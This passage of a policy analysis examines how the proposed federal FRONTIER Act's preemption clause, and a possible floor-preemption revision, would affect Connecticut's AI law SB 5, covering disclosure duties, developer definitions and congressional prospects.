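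SB 5's safety depends on the limits in the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause. The Act's provisions on disclosure and audits apply only to catastrophic risks, which a notice that a program scores nurses does not address. If a committee deleted the phrase "with respect to any Covered Subject Area", the clause would bar new duties on nearly anyone who makes or owns an AI model. This would immediately endanger SB 5's duties on vendors in section 8 and on image generators in section 15. In future versions of the bill, these limits are worth checking before the list of exceptions, because the exception for deployers does not allow states to regulate how developers train, evaluate or release models.

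The incident-reporting provision is the widest of the three areas. It covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and mentions catastrophic harm only as an example. SB 5 requires no such reports from chatbot operators. If Connecticut later copied California's requirement to report each year how often chatbots refer users to crisis lines, an operator might argue that federal law preempted it. The exception for minors would protect only part of such a rule.

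### What Connecticut would give up and what it would gain

The bills would restrict Connecticut's next AI law more than they would restrict SB 5. The state's working group must propose rules for general-purpose models by 1 February 2027. If the group recommended yearly audits for frontier developers, as Illinois will require, the FRONTIER Act would probably block them.

The FRONTIER Act might not block a risk mandate. Section 9 lists disclosure, outside checking and reporting, but not a duty to make a model safer. The duty to eliminate catastrophic dangers, which the Senate cut from SB 5, falls outside all three areas, so Connecticut could argue that the bill lets it pass such a rule. A developer would reply that the rule conflicts with the federal scheme as a whole, and might win. But on its wording alone, the Act restricts state disclosure duties for frontier developers more than state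 duties to make models safer.

The June draft has the opposite effect. It would preserve notices about products in use and bar states from regulating how companies build models. It would probably have preempted a duty of care like the one in Colorado's 2024 Act to the extent that the duty governed training, but it would leave Connecticut's notices in place. Whether a disclosure law is more likely than a risk mandate to survive preemption therefore depends on which text Congress chooses.

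In exchange, Connecticut's attorney general would gain powers that SB 5 does not give him. Under the FRONTIER Act, he could opt in to receive developers' audit and incident reports and could seek up to $1 million per violation for each day it continued, compared with $1,000 per violation under section 2 of SB 5. This would be a good trade for the state if the federal rules survived, but *Congress moves at tech pace* warns that they might not survive review and calls displacing state laws before finding out a "bold bet." If a court struck down the federal duties but left the preemption of state law in place, developers could be subject to neither set of rules.

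### Whether a floor would end the patchwork

On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a revised bill that would change section 9(b) to "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. She had not released the full text by 29 November.

The sponsors had presented the July bill as a solution to differing state rules. In the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, promised uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". A federal floor cannot deliver uniformity because states could still set stricter rules. If the federal deadline for reporting most incidents were 15 days, as in the June draft, New York's 72-hour deadline would still apply, and another state could choose 48 hours. Developers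 would still have to track legislation in every state. The floor would displace only weaker state rules, which add little burden because developers already have to meet the stricter ones.

A federal floor would do more for the public in states that have no frontier law, since developers would owe the federal duties everywhere. That is a good reason to pass one, but it isn't the reason the industry gives for preemption. CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted in support of the July bill, and a floor would give it even less of what it wants than that bill would.

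Neither version of the FRONTIER Act would do much for employers or companies that make chatbots, because the bill addresses catastrophic risk. The hospital group that recruits in five places would still face five sets of hiring rules. If differing rules on everyday AI are the main burden of the patchwork, the bill would not reduce it.

A floor also requires someone to decide which law is more protective. This is easy for the minimum wage, because anyone can compare two numbers. It is much harder for frontier developers. SB 5, like California's law, defines a large developer by yearly revenue above $500 million. The FRONTIER Act looks at the past three years and requires revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI. Suppose two companies have each trained a model above the computing threshold:

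| | Yearly revenue | Yearly spending on AI | Large under SB 5? | Large under the FRONTIER Act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established software company | $2 billion | $200 million | Yes | No |
| New AI laboratory | $100 million | $1 billion | No | Yes |

The state definition protects people better than the federal one against the software company but less well against the laboratory, so neither is more protective overall.

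The answer also depends on whether a judge compares the laws as a whole or provision by provision. Section 2 of SB 5 is weaker than the FRONTIER Act overall, because it requires no safety framework, audit or report to the state, but its rules for employees are stronger, because the federal bill has none. Connecticut would therefore want a judge to compare individual provisions, while a developer that objected to sending updates to a whistleblower would want the laws compared as a whole.

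Unless the bill named another decision-maker, courts would settle these questions one lawsuit at a time, and different courts could disagree. Congress could instead let the Commerce Department decide, but Trump has already told that department to identify state AI laws that are too burdensome. A definition in the statute would be better because it would leave less to argue about. Federal medical privacy rules, for example, preserve state laws that are "more stringent" and define that term to include laws that give patients greater access to their records.

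### What changes in January 2027

The FRONTIER Act will expire when this Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first. By September, it had not moved beyond referral to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Its sponsors could introduce it again, and preemption could also return in a larger bill that Congress is reluctant to reject, as supporters hoped in 2025.

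Democrats will hold the House majority in the new Congress, so they will choose which bills reach the committees and the floor, and another ten-year moratorium is very unlikely to pass there. Trahan's version may still not get a vote. Axios expected in June that a Democratic House would probably work from the party's own AI framework instead of her deal with Obernolte. Three Democrats also sponsored the July bill, so the party is not united against preemption.

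Senate negotiators were working on a different approach, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. A duty of care is a risk mandate, so Connecticut could lose some of its disclosure rules to a federal law that requires more of companies than SB 5 does. How much it lost would depend on which state laws the final text overrode. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so either party would struggle to pass a ceiling or a floor alone.

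President Trump can veto any bill Congress passes, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. A veto would leave state law in place, so if he rejected a federal floor as too burdensome for industry, Connecticut would keep every section of SB 5. His veto is more useful as a bargaining tool. He could threaten to veto a child safety or frontier bill that Democrats wanted unless it also overrode state laws, and Democrats would then have to decide how much of those laws to give up for a federal one.
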